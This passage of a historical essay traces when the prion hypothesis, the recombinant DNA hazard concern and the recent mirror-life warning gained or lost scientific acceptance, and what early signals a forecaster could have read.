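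Healthy animals also had the gene for PrP, and it was just as active in their brains as in infected ones. Some researchers concluded that PrP was unrelated to the infectious agent, which they expected to be foreign to the body. Others looked for a harmless form of the protein in healthy brains and found one that enzymes digested easily. The two forms appeared to have the same amino acid sequence, and later work indicated that they fold differently. Griffith's mechanism required healthy animals to have the gene, because a misfolded protein needs a normal one to convert.

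A virus had still not been ruled out. Prusiner (1991) acknowledged in *Molecular Biology of Prion Diseases* that the purified material contained about 100,000 molecules of PrP for each infectious dose, so some much rarer ingredient might have been responsible. Infectious material with less than one molecule of PrP per dose, a result Prusiner also described, would have counted strongly against PrP as the cause, but nobody had found any.

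In 1989 researchers linked Gerstmann–Sträussler–Scheinker disease, a rare inherited brain disease, to a mutation that changes a single amino acid in PrP. Prusiner's laboratory then gave mice a PrP gene with the same mutation, and the mice developed spongy brains though nobody had deliberately infected them. Someone who believed a virus caused the disease could suppose that the mutation makes people and mice vulnerable to a virus that is almost everywhere. The prion hypothesis explains the disease without this extra assumption, because the mutant protein misfolds by itself and can then spread the misfolding if someone injects it into another animal.

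The mutations also explained why Libyan Jews in Israel developed CJD about 30 times as often as other Israelis. The patients carried a mutation in the PrP gene. Some investigators had previously blamed a habit of eating lightly cooked sheep's brains. Prusiner speculates that prions might have met much less skepticism if researchers had discovered the mutations before they found that CJD could be transmitted.

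If misfolded PrP spreads by converting normal PrP, an animal without any PrP should be immune. In 1993 Büeler and colleagues, working with Weissmann, reported that mice engineered to lack the PrP gene stayed healthy after being injected with mouse scrapie. Adriano Aguzzi, a neuropathologist then in Zurich, called this "really the tipping point" for him in a 2011 *Science* profile of the skeptic Laura Manuelidis. But the same result would be expected if the agent were Kimberlin's virino, which also needs a host protein, or a virus that uses PrP to enter cells. The experiment was therefore strong evidence that PrP is necessary for the disease, but weak evidence that it is sufficient.

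In 1994 the geneticist Reed Wickner proposed that prions cause two odd traits in yeast, which the cells pass on without any change in their genes. He suggested that an altered form of a normal protein converts the normal copies. The yeast proteins are different from PrP, so this was not direct evidence about scrapie, but it made the general idea of a self-propagating protein less strange.

### Mad cow disease

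Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in the mid-1980s. Many investigators blamed feed made from the remains of sheep with scrapie. The government banned such feed in 1988, but by 1991 more than 28,500 cattle had died. On March 20, 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, ministers announced that ten young people had a new form of CJD and that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause. The public panicked, and doctors eventually diagnosed the new form in about 175 people in the United Kingdom.

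The announcement made prions famous, but the field had been growing for years. *Visual Rhetoric and the Promotion of Scientific Ideas* (Reeves, 2011) counts 96 research reports on prion diseases from 1975 to 1980 and 436 from 1981 to 1991, a rise from about 16 a year to about 40. BSE in cattle may have contributed to the rise after 1986, but the human cases came too late to do so. Prusiner had also been well funded for a long time. *Stanley Ben Prusiner*, an encyclopedia entry, reports from a single source that he received $56 million from the NIH between 1975 and 1997. The crisis probably brought in more money, especially in Britain.

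BSE probably had less effect on belief. The Royal Society dates the beginning of acceptance to the early 1990s, and Prusiner had won the Lasker Award, a leading American prize for medical research, in 1994. The crisis also had little bearing on the dispute over whether the agent was a virus or a prion, since either one in beef would have called for much the same precautions. David Asher of the US Food and Drug Administration, who doubted that PrP was the infectious agent, said that uncertainty about the cause had not prevented sensible public health decisions.

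BSE may have had an indirect effect, because it gave people outside the field a reason to learn about prions and made prion research more useful. In *Evidence Links Mad-Cow Cattle Disease to Similar Disease in Humans*, Kolata (1996) reported that a London team had used a characteristic protein to connect the cattle disease with the human one.

### The Nobel Prize and the dissenters

Prusiner was the sole winner of the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The *Spokesman-Review* reported a near-consensus that he had been right, and quoted praise from the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who had doubted him for years. But in the *Independent*, Charles Arthur wrote that the prize surprised even the theory's backers.

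Ralf Pettersson, a member of the Nobel committee, said that the details remained to be solved but that nobody could object to the essential role of PrP. This is a weaker claim than saying that the protein alone is enough to cause infection. Prusiner conceded in his Nobel lecture that some small additional molecule might be essential, and said that creating infectivity from synthetic protein, which nobody had yet done, would help to settle the issue.

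In 1998 Bruce Chesebro, a virologist at the NIH, wrote in *Science* that there were "no definitive data on the nature of prions". Manuelidis, a neuropathologist at Yale, held that a virus causes these diseases and that abnormal PrP is the body's reaction to it. In 2007 she reported finding virus-like particles in infected tissue but not in uninfected samples. Chesebro, who sympathized with her, replied that this was only a correlation. Weissmann thought her experiments were sound but that she forced the results to fit her virus theory.

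The dissenters had some good points. Researchers sometimes found misfolded PrP in tissue that was not infectious, and sometimes found none in tissue that was. Scrapie also comes in strains with different incubation times, and each strain keeps its incubation time as it passes from animal to animal. A virus's genes would easily explain this. Supporters of the prion hypothesis answer that PrP can misfold into several shapes, each of which reproduces itself. They can also point out that nobody has found a virus after decades of looking.

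New experiments weakened the case for a virus. Around 2001 Claudio Soto developed a way to multiply misfolded PrP in the laboratory without living cells or any viruses inside them. Mice injected with the product became ill, and Chesebro began to lean toward prions. In 2004 Prusiner's laboratory grew a piece of PrP in bacteria, formed it into fibers and injected them into mice that overproduced the same piece. These mice developed disease too, but skeptics could reply that animals with so much PrP might have become ill anyway.

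In 2010 Jiyan Ma's group at Ohio State University avoided that problem by using normal mice. They made PrP misfold by mixing it with lipids, then injected the mixture into the animals' brains, causing prion disease. Surachai Supattapone of Dartmouth College, who had done similar work, said the data showed that prions exist and are not viruses. But he had also written in 2010 that three decades of research had not directly proved the strict hypothesis that protein acts alone. By May 2011 nobody had replicated Ma's result. Contamination was also a concern, because traces of infected brain can linger on laboratory equipment.

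After the prize, doubting prions became riskier than believing in them. Prusiner says the prize cleared his path to funding, while Manuelidis says her struggle for grants began with it. Maurizio Pocchiari, a neurologist in Rome who accepted neither a conventional virus nor protein alone as the infectious agent, said it was very easy to publish if you were aligned with the prion hypothesis. Other skeptics rarely spoke out, according to the *Science* profile. Manuelidis, who had tenure, asked, "What can they do to me?" Scientists may therefore have agreed about prions less in private than in public after 1997, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

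### When acceptance came, and what was visible in 1990

Counting papers that use the word "prion" is a poor way to date acceptance. Reeves found that by 1992 about two-thirds of articles on these diseases used prion terms, but many of the researchers who used them were skeptical of the theory. Once the gene was known as the prion protein gene, even people who thought a virus caused the diseases found it awkward to avoid the word.

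The lowest level of acceptance, freedom to raise the idea, probably came in the mid to late 1980s. In a 1988 review, Pocchiari and two colleagues noted that some authors were skeptical but said the hypothesis had aroused tremendous interest. The middle level came at about the same time or earlier, at least for Prusiner, whose laboratory published 119 papers between 1981 and 1991. So an idea can be funded and published while many people in the field still resent the person proposing it.

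Acceptance of the prion hypothesis reached its highest level between about 1993 and 1997. The Scientist reported in 1997 that most scientists accepted the hypothesis. *The prion dilemma confounding science educators*, a 2013 complaint by skeptical teachers, says that most biology textbooks had treated misfolded PrP as the cause for 20 years. Scientists took longer to agree that the protein acts alone, and some specialists had still not agreed in 2010.

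By about 1990, an observer could have known about the inherited mutation and the mice that became ill without infection. Scientists whose careers depended on finding a viral nucleic acid had searched for eight years without success. New methods for deleting a chosen gene from mice also made it possible to test whether animals without PrP could catch scrapie. These were good reasons to expect wider acceptance within a decade, and it came in three to seven years. But even Prusiner wrote in 1991 that the data could not exclude a nucleic acid.

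Earlier signals would have been much less useful for predicting when acceptance would come. Someone who expected it soon after Alper's and Griffith's work in 1967 would have waited about 25 years. Press attention was also a poor guide to the evidence. The *New York Times* was already connecting prions with Alzheimer's disease in 1983, when the case for prions was still "very shaky", as Aguzzi later put it.

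## Recombinant DNA safety, 1971 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Molecular biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, and some worried that it could create new diseases. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and scientists complied, although the technique had harmed nobody. By 1982 biologists were much less worried. Unlike the ideas of continental drift and prions, this was a concern about a hazard. It gained acceptance much faster than either idea did but didn't keep it.

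### Joining DNA

Restriction enzymes are bacterial proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and her colleague Ronald Davis found that one of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI will cling together, and a second enzyme can seal the join. A researcher can therefore clone a gene by cutting open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, inserting the foreign DNA, and putting the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the ring as it multiplies, producing a colony of cells that all carry the foreign DNA.

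Most researchers used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Their strain, K-12, probably couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but it might pass its new genes to hardier strains before it died. By 1973 scientists were discussing eleven possible hazards, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). For example, bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer, and bacteria carrying resistance genes might make antibiotics less effective.

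Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, recalls that they moved viral cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

### Pollack's objection

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz was to find out whether SV40 genes could multiply in *E. coli*. In June she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into the human population.

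The fear had some basis. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people. Their cancer rates seemed normal, but researchers did not yet have enough data to be sure.

Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, proposing that scientists give up some of their right to follow their curiosity regardless of the consequences. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), the two men never sent it because they feared retaliation from James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who directed the laboratory. Three years later Watson signed a public letter with a similar warning.

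Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and had dropped the plan by early 1972. Mertz probably gave up more. In June 1972 she used EcoRI to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, and putting the result into bacteria could have made her the first to clone a gene. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had done so, she said she had sterilized the material instead. Yi (2025) points out in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that more senior scientists later got the patents.

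Others kept their doubts private. Berg presented his plan at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and about eighty people argued over it until midnight. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said nothing, even when Berg asked for his opinion. Crick later told a friend that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* but would risk fruit-fly genes. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) attributes his silence to preoccupation with other work and a distaste for political argument. If that is right, Crick wasn't falsifying his preferences in Kuran's sense, though observers couldn't have known that from his silence.

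In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to discuss the dangers of tumor viruses. They found no evidence that any virus they studied caused cancer in people. Berg then had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40. Nobody was ill, but the tests showed that all of them had been exposed, so the virus had clearly escaped from its dishes.

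### From a half-hour discussion to a moratorium

The concern spread beyond tumor viruses in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, revealed that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance genes and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, where it multiplied. Someone remarked that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and the chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning, after many people had left.

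Those who remained agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, but according to Peterson only a slim majority wanted to publicize the letter. The chairs then consulted all the participants by mail and found similar views, with strong support for sending the letter and a slim majority for publishing it in *Science*. Some participants evidently thought the concern deserved a committee but did not want it publicized. If a few more had opposed publication, the letter would have stayed private and the concern might have spread more slowly.

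In an early version of their letter, Singer and Söll (1973) told the Academy that most attendees thought some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The Academy asked Berg to lead a study group. Meanwhile John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Yi regards this as the experiment that led to the moratorium, because it suggested that bacteria could carry genes from almost any species, including dangerous ones.

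Berg's group met for one day in April 1974 and published its letter in July. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The group acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The moratorium lasted about seven months. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

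### Why scientists complied

The eleven signatories were hard to dismiss. Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and Berg, David Baltimore and Daniel Nathans would each win one by 1980. Several were also among the people best placed to do the experiments they wanted to stop, so they were arguing against their own interests.

Their sacrifice had limits, though. Berg had already abandoned his experiment. The group asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to join other animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow had done. This work had the most obvious commercial promise. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

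Cohen also had a defensive reason to sign. Fredrickson, drawing on a book by the journalist John Lear, reports that Cohen learned Berg's group had no plasmid experts, feared the group would restrict his kind of research in particular, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to endorse the group's report. A scientist in Cohen's position might sign because he believes the warning, or because he expects restrictions and wants to influence them. Later warnings from staff of AI companies are ambiguous in the same way.

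The field was also small and easy to reach. Only 143 people had registered for the Gordon Conference, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI. One commercial supplier shipped its enzymes with a notice forbidding their use in the deferred experiments. Governments paid for most of the research, and Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments named in the letter. Cobb notes that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. The signatories therefore had to persuade only the few laboratories able to do the work.

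Nobody had suffered an accident with recombinant DNA, but in 1973 the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in London and killed two people. Peterson thinks the escape helps explain why public support for the moratorium was even stronger in Britain than in the United States.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting at Asilomar, held from February 24 to 27, 1975, brought together 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The organizers limited the discussion to laboratory hazards, setting aside biological weapons and the question of whether anyone should alter genes at all. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

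Leaving out the ethical questions probably made agreement much easier. At the Sicilian summer school in 1971, people had talked about ethics all evening, and Berg had hardly been able to discuss health. Biologists could at least hope to answer a question about containment with methods they knew.

Even so, the participants nearly failed to agree. Some didn't want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the moratorium became permanent. Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting stricter safety rules for the riskier ones. One working group proposed six classes, from experiments with insignificant hazards to ones that nobody should attempt. Sydney Brenner, of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside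 the laboratory. People who disagreed about the danger could still accept such a scheme because it allowed most of the work to continue.

On the third evening the lawyers described what might happen if someone got hurt. One of them discussed negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the research. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to unite and finish the job themselves. The organizers spent that night drafting a statement.

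Berg put it to a show of hands the next day, as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, but they included Cohen and Watson, two of the eleven who had signed the letter in July. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria, thought most of those present knew too little about disease to judge the hazards, but he voted in favor because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The vote is good evidence that scientists would accept the rules, but weaker evidence of how many thought the danger was real.

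A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, as well as biological containment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Organization had a central role in advising on the research in Europe.

### The Cambridge hearings

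The public debate began as scientists were settling their own. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper and held hearings in the summer of 1976. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci turned a question of research policy into one of public health, asking why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities.

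The city council halted the research for three months and appointed a board of citizens, including clerical workers, physicians and neighborhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work proceed under stricter rules than the NIH's, and the city then banned P4 research. David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, complained that the city was forbidding experiments that the NIH allowed.

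Scientists had hoped to avoid outside regulation by acting first, but were now getting it anyway. Members of Congress were drafting bills too. In March, Singer (1977) warned a correspondent that many different local rules would cause confusion. She wanted the NIH guidelines to apply everywhere, including in private companies. Others had a growing incentive to argue that the danger was small.

### New evidence, and old evidence reconsidered

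In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA into K-12 could not make it cause an epidemic. The conclusion was influential but not entirely new. Fredrickson points out that a working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but that participants had too little time to consider them. Anderson and a colleague had also presented evidence there that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The case for safety was stronger in 1977, but scientists were also more willing to listen to it because they now had more to lose from seeming worried. Some participants at Falmouth still thought that the transfer of genes to wild strains needed more study.

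NIH researchers led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe ran a more direct test. Polyoma is a virus that causes tumors in rodents, and mice catch it easily. The team inserted its DNA into a weakened form of K-12, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. If bacteria could spread a tumor virus in the way Pollack had feared, some of the mice should have become infected. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of them. Critics replied that some other combinations of the DNA did infect mice when injected, and that one virus could not stand for every possible experiment. The result was still strong evidence against the particular danger that had started the debate. The NIH's own rules had delayed the experiment by requiring the highest level of containment.

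The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. Over the next few years it loosened them further, until most routine work with E. coli K-12 needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

Watson changed his mind earlier than most. At Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. By the late 1970s Watson was saying publicly that he regretted signing the 1974 letter and that the danger was imaginary.

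Attitudes in Cambridge changed as well. When the biotechnology company Biogen applied to expand there in 1982, no citizens came to the hearings to object. The city had lost much of its manufacturing, and Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. The head of another company, the Genetics Institute, recalled that Vellucci promised to "roast" him at a public hearing but privately assured him that the company was welcome. This was preference falsification in the opposite direction from usual, because Vellucci was exaggerating a worry he no longer held strongly.

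### Was the worry a mistake?

Later experience suggests that most experiments posed little danger. Biologists have cloned genes on an enormous scale since the NIH relaxed its rules, with no known epidemic. The original precautions therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster, since most of them were soon dropped. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria generally can't make working proteins from these genes without further engineering.

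Fredrickson argues that none of this should count in judging Asilomar, because nobody in 1975 could have known it. He excludes the technology's later benefits for the same reason. Fredrickson had issued the NIH guidelines and so had a stake in the verdict, but his principle seems right. By that standard the moratorium was sensible. It delayed two types of experiment for seven months while scientists considered a harm that might have been irreversible.

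The containment rules are harder to defend, especially after 1977. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at other laboratories. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took his gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delays in Cambridge. The rules also didn't always work. Researchers in San Francisco broke them while racing to clone the insulin gene.

Historians reached no single verdict at the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. They wrote less about whether the organisms had been dangerous than about who got to define the danger. Yi emphasizes the commercial interests that predated the meeting. Scheffler finds that strict local rules eventually helped the biotechnology industry around Boston, because companies preferred a settled rule to the risk of a sudden ban. Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the city had already been through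 its dispute over the research. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules. Scientists met again at Asilomar in February 2025 and discussed newer worries such as mirror life, a concern that had followed a similar path.

Pollack and Cobb complain that the scientists at Asilomar treated the matter as purely technical and never asked whether some experiments were worth doing. They could find only one later case, up to 2022, in which scientists chose to pause potentially dangerous experiments. That was a 60-day halt in 2012 to research that made bird flu more transmissible. If Pollack and Cobb are right, voluntary moratoria are very rare, and Asilomar's fame makes them seem more common than they are.

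### Dates of acceptance and reversal

The concern reached the lowest level of acceptance between June 1971, when Pollack thought it unsafe to publish, and June 1973, when a conference voted to write to the Academy. It reached the middle level in early 1974, when Berg began forming the Academy's study group. Nobody surveyed how many molecular biologists believed in the danger, but if acting on a worry is enough, the concern reached the highest level with the moratorium of July 1974, three years after Pollack's telephone call and 13 months after Boyer's announcement.

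Watson called for an end to the moratorium in February 1975, an early sign of the reversal. Expert opinion probably changed mostly in 1977 and 1978, and official policy followed between the end of 1978 and 1982. The concern therefore stayed at its peak acceptance for about four years. A 1973 forecast that biologists would soon treat recombinant DNA as a serious hazard would have been correct in 1975 and wrong in 1982, so a forecasting question about such a concern can be resolved only if it specifies a date for checking the answer.

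## Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and said nobody should create them. Several of these scientists had previously hoped to make such bacteria. By the spring of 2026, UNESCO, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a UN scientific board had all taken up the warning. Like the fear of recombinant DNA, this is a hazard concern, but its outcome is still unknown. Forecasters can therefore record the signals before hindsight distorts them.

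### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things almost always use only one form, building DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

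Mirror molecules are already useful by themselves. The body's enzymes can't easily break them down, so drugs made from them may last longer and provoke a weaker immune reaction. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes such molecules as "not a focus of concern". But the same properties could be dangerous in something that multiplies.

The immune system detects bacteria with receptors that 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, compares to gloves. If a mirror bacterium doesn't fit them, the body may not notice it. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) argued that mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked until they killed their host. It cited experiments in which mirror proteins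 did not reliably trigger antibodies. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, so mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species.

The paper said only that this could not be ruled out. AAI (2025) notes that some immune defenses depend less on handedness and might still respond. It is also unclear whether the cells that swallow bacteria could kill mirror ones. Food might also be scarce for mirror bacteria, since many nutrients are chiral. But Yasmine Belkaid, an immunologist who signed the paper, said they would have more to eat than researchers had previously thought.

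### A warning that nobody took up

The concern predates 2024. Chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992, and two chemists at Purdue University responded with a letter in *Science*. In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) recalled their warning that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". *Wired* magazine raised the same danger in 2010. Neither warning had much effect. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says the argument was almost entirely theoretical at the time.

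In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a history in MIT Technology Review (Ornes, 2026), says everybody there thought the idea was cool. The foundation then awarded $3 million for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, Asimov Press). Public agencies in China and Germany also funded mirror biology.

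John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended the meeting, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Chemists and cell builders didn't know how far each other's work had advanced. The knowledge needed to see the problem was scattered among fields whose researchers rarely spoke to one another. Preference falsification doesn't seem to explain why the problem was missed, because the Purdue chemists could publish in a leading journal and the people in Virginia seem to have been sincerely enthusiastic.

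### From a dinner to 38 signatures

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, started compiling files on catastrophic biological risks around 2016. Someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt had already warned about gene drives, a technology he pioneered that can spread a genetic change through a wild population.

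Esvelt grew worried, but wasn't an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022, he described the problem to Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and then asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew. He says none of them could reassure him, and that part of the argument was new to each of them.

Relman then worked on a more formal investigation with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago who studies the origin of life, and others. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies.

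This was a serious attempt to find errors, but it also selected for agreement, since experts who remained unconvinced were unlikely to sign the paper. It would be useful to know how many experts remained unconvinced.

In the second half of 2024 the group wrote the paper and a 299-page technical report. Its members also briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the NIH, the National Science Foundation, the UN, and the British and Singaporean governments. Glass says they were trying not to blindside anybody. The Sloan Foundation made a grant that year for "scientist-led dialogues" on the threat. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* lists the grant under James Wagstaff, a structural biologist who had worked at Open Philanthropy. By the time the public heard of the concern, the group had written the report, and a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, existed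 to organize the discussion.

In Granovetter's model, somebody has to act first and alone. The organizers avoided that by gathering signatories in private and publishing all the names at once. As a result, outsiders had almost no warning. The private conversations lasted 34 months, from the dinner to the paper, but someone who read only journals would have seen little except a letter from 1992 and several grants to work *towards* mirror cells.

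### Who signed, and what it cost them

The 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China and India. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Their specialties ranged from plant immunity to microbial ecology. Craig Venter, a pioneer of synthetic cells, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist, were among them. Most of the authors wrote that they had been skeptical at first.

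The most striking names belonged to people abandoning their own plans. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant. She and Michael Kay, a biochemist, had hoped to help create mirror life. Adamala says she is embarrassed that she wasn't the one who raised the risks. Glass came to fear that his two decades of work on synthetic cells could make mirror cells possible, though he had not set out to make them.

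These statements went against the scientists' own interests, though the sacrifice was limited. The paper called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and for controls on a few of the most important components. It asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and said much synthetic cell research should continue. Kay still works on mirror-image drugs, and described their promise to immunologists in April 2026 (Kay (2026)). Another signatory, Sebastian Oehm, cofounded a company that explores mirror proteins. Berg's 1974 letter also asked for the least restraint on the experiments with the most commercial promise. It may still be right to treat drug molecules differently from mirror bacteria, since the molecules cannot multiply.

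### Meetings and official positions

Scientists discussed mirror life at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, then at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The US National Academies held a workshop later that month. Another 2025 meeting, on biosafety, drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

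Counting these meetings would exaggerate how widely the concern had spread, because many of them trace back to one small group. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested and sponsored the National Academies workshop, helped pay for the biosafety meeting along with the NIH, and sponsored the session where Kay spoke. It also provides the secretariat for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Coefficient Giving and Sloan are among the Fund's donors. Still, respected institutions agreed to host the discussions, which they probably wouldn't have done for an idea they thought absurd.

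Official positions are somewhat better evidence. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief called for international "red lines" well before the technology exists. WHO's questions and answers, published a month earlier, follow the *Science* paper closely, sometimes nearly word for word, so they add little independent assessment. The Fund's entry in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organization jointly stated that mirror organisms should never be created. It also lists a British government commitment to work on the risks.

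Sloan and other large philanthropies announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In 2019 the mood had favored such work, although the funding then came mainly from public agencies. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who wrote the paper don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

### The critics

Hardly anyone in the debate argues for making mirror bacteria. Even their possible use as factories for mirror drugs has lost most of its appeal, because chemists can increasingly make the molecules directly. Critics mainly dispute how dangerous the bacteria would be and how much other research should be given up to prevent them.

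Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the most detailed case against early restrictions. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported. A cell has hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs. Zhu proposes treating the first ordinary cell built this way as a checkpoint, and thinks there would still be time afterwards to regulate mirror cells.

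Oehm replies in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that a line drawn just before the final bad outcome leaves no margin if someone crosses it. The two sides disagree about how much of the knowledge gained from an ordinary synthetic cell would carry over to a mirror one. Adamala and colleagues expect much of it to carry over, while Zhu stresses how much harder a mirror cell would be to make.

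The practical dispute is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and mirror versions could produce mirror drugs in quantity. Adamala would stop there because she thinks the remaining steps to mirror life would be fairly straightforward. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from success. He has a direct stake in the dispute, but he also knows better than most how hard the work is.

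David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the *Science* paper overstated the danger. He points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. Other critics note that the sugar chains on bacteria already vary in handedness, so the immune system might recognize a whole mirror bacterium more easily than a single mirror protein. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild. He ranks the danger about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, but wants people to keep studying it.

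WHO says that only a few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and that even new drugs for people could not protect every affected species. This seems right, but it matters only if mirror bacteria can infect and spread. Esvelt says nobody has seriously challenged the central hypothesis. That is too dismissive of the immune evidence Perrin cites, although that evidence, like much of the evidence on Esvelt's side, is about isolated molecules.

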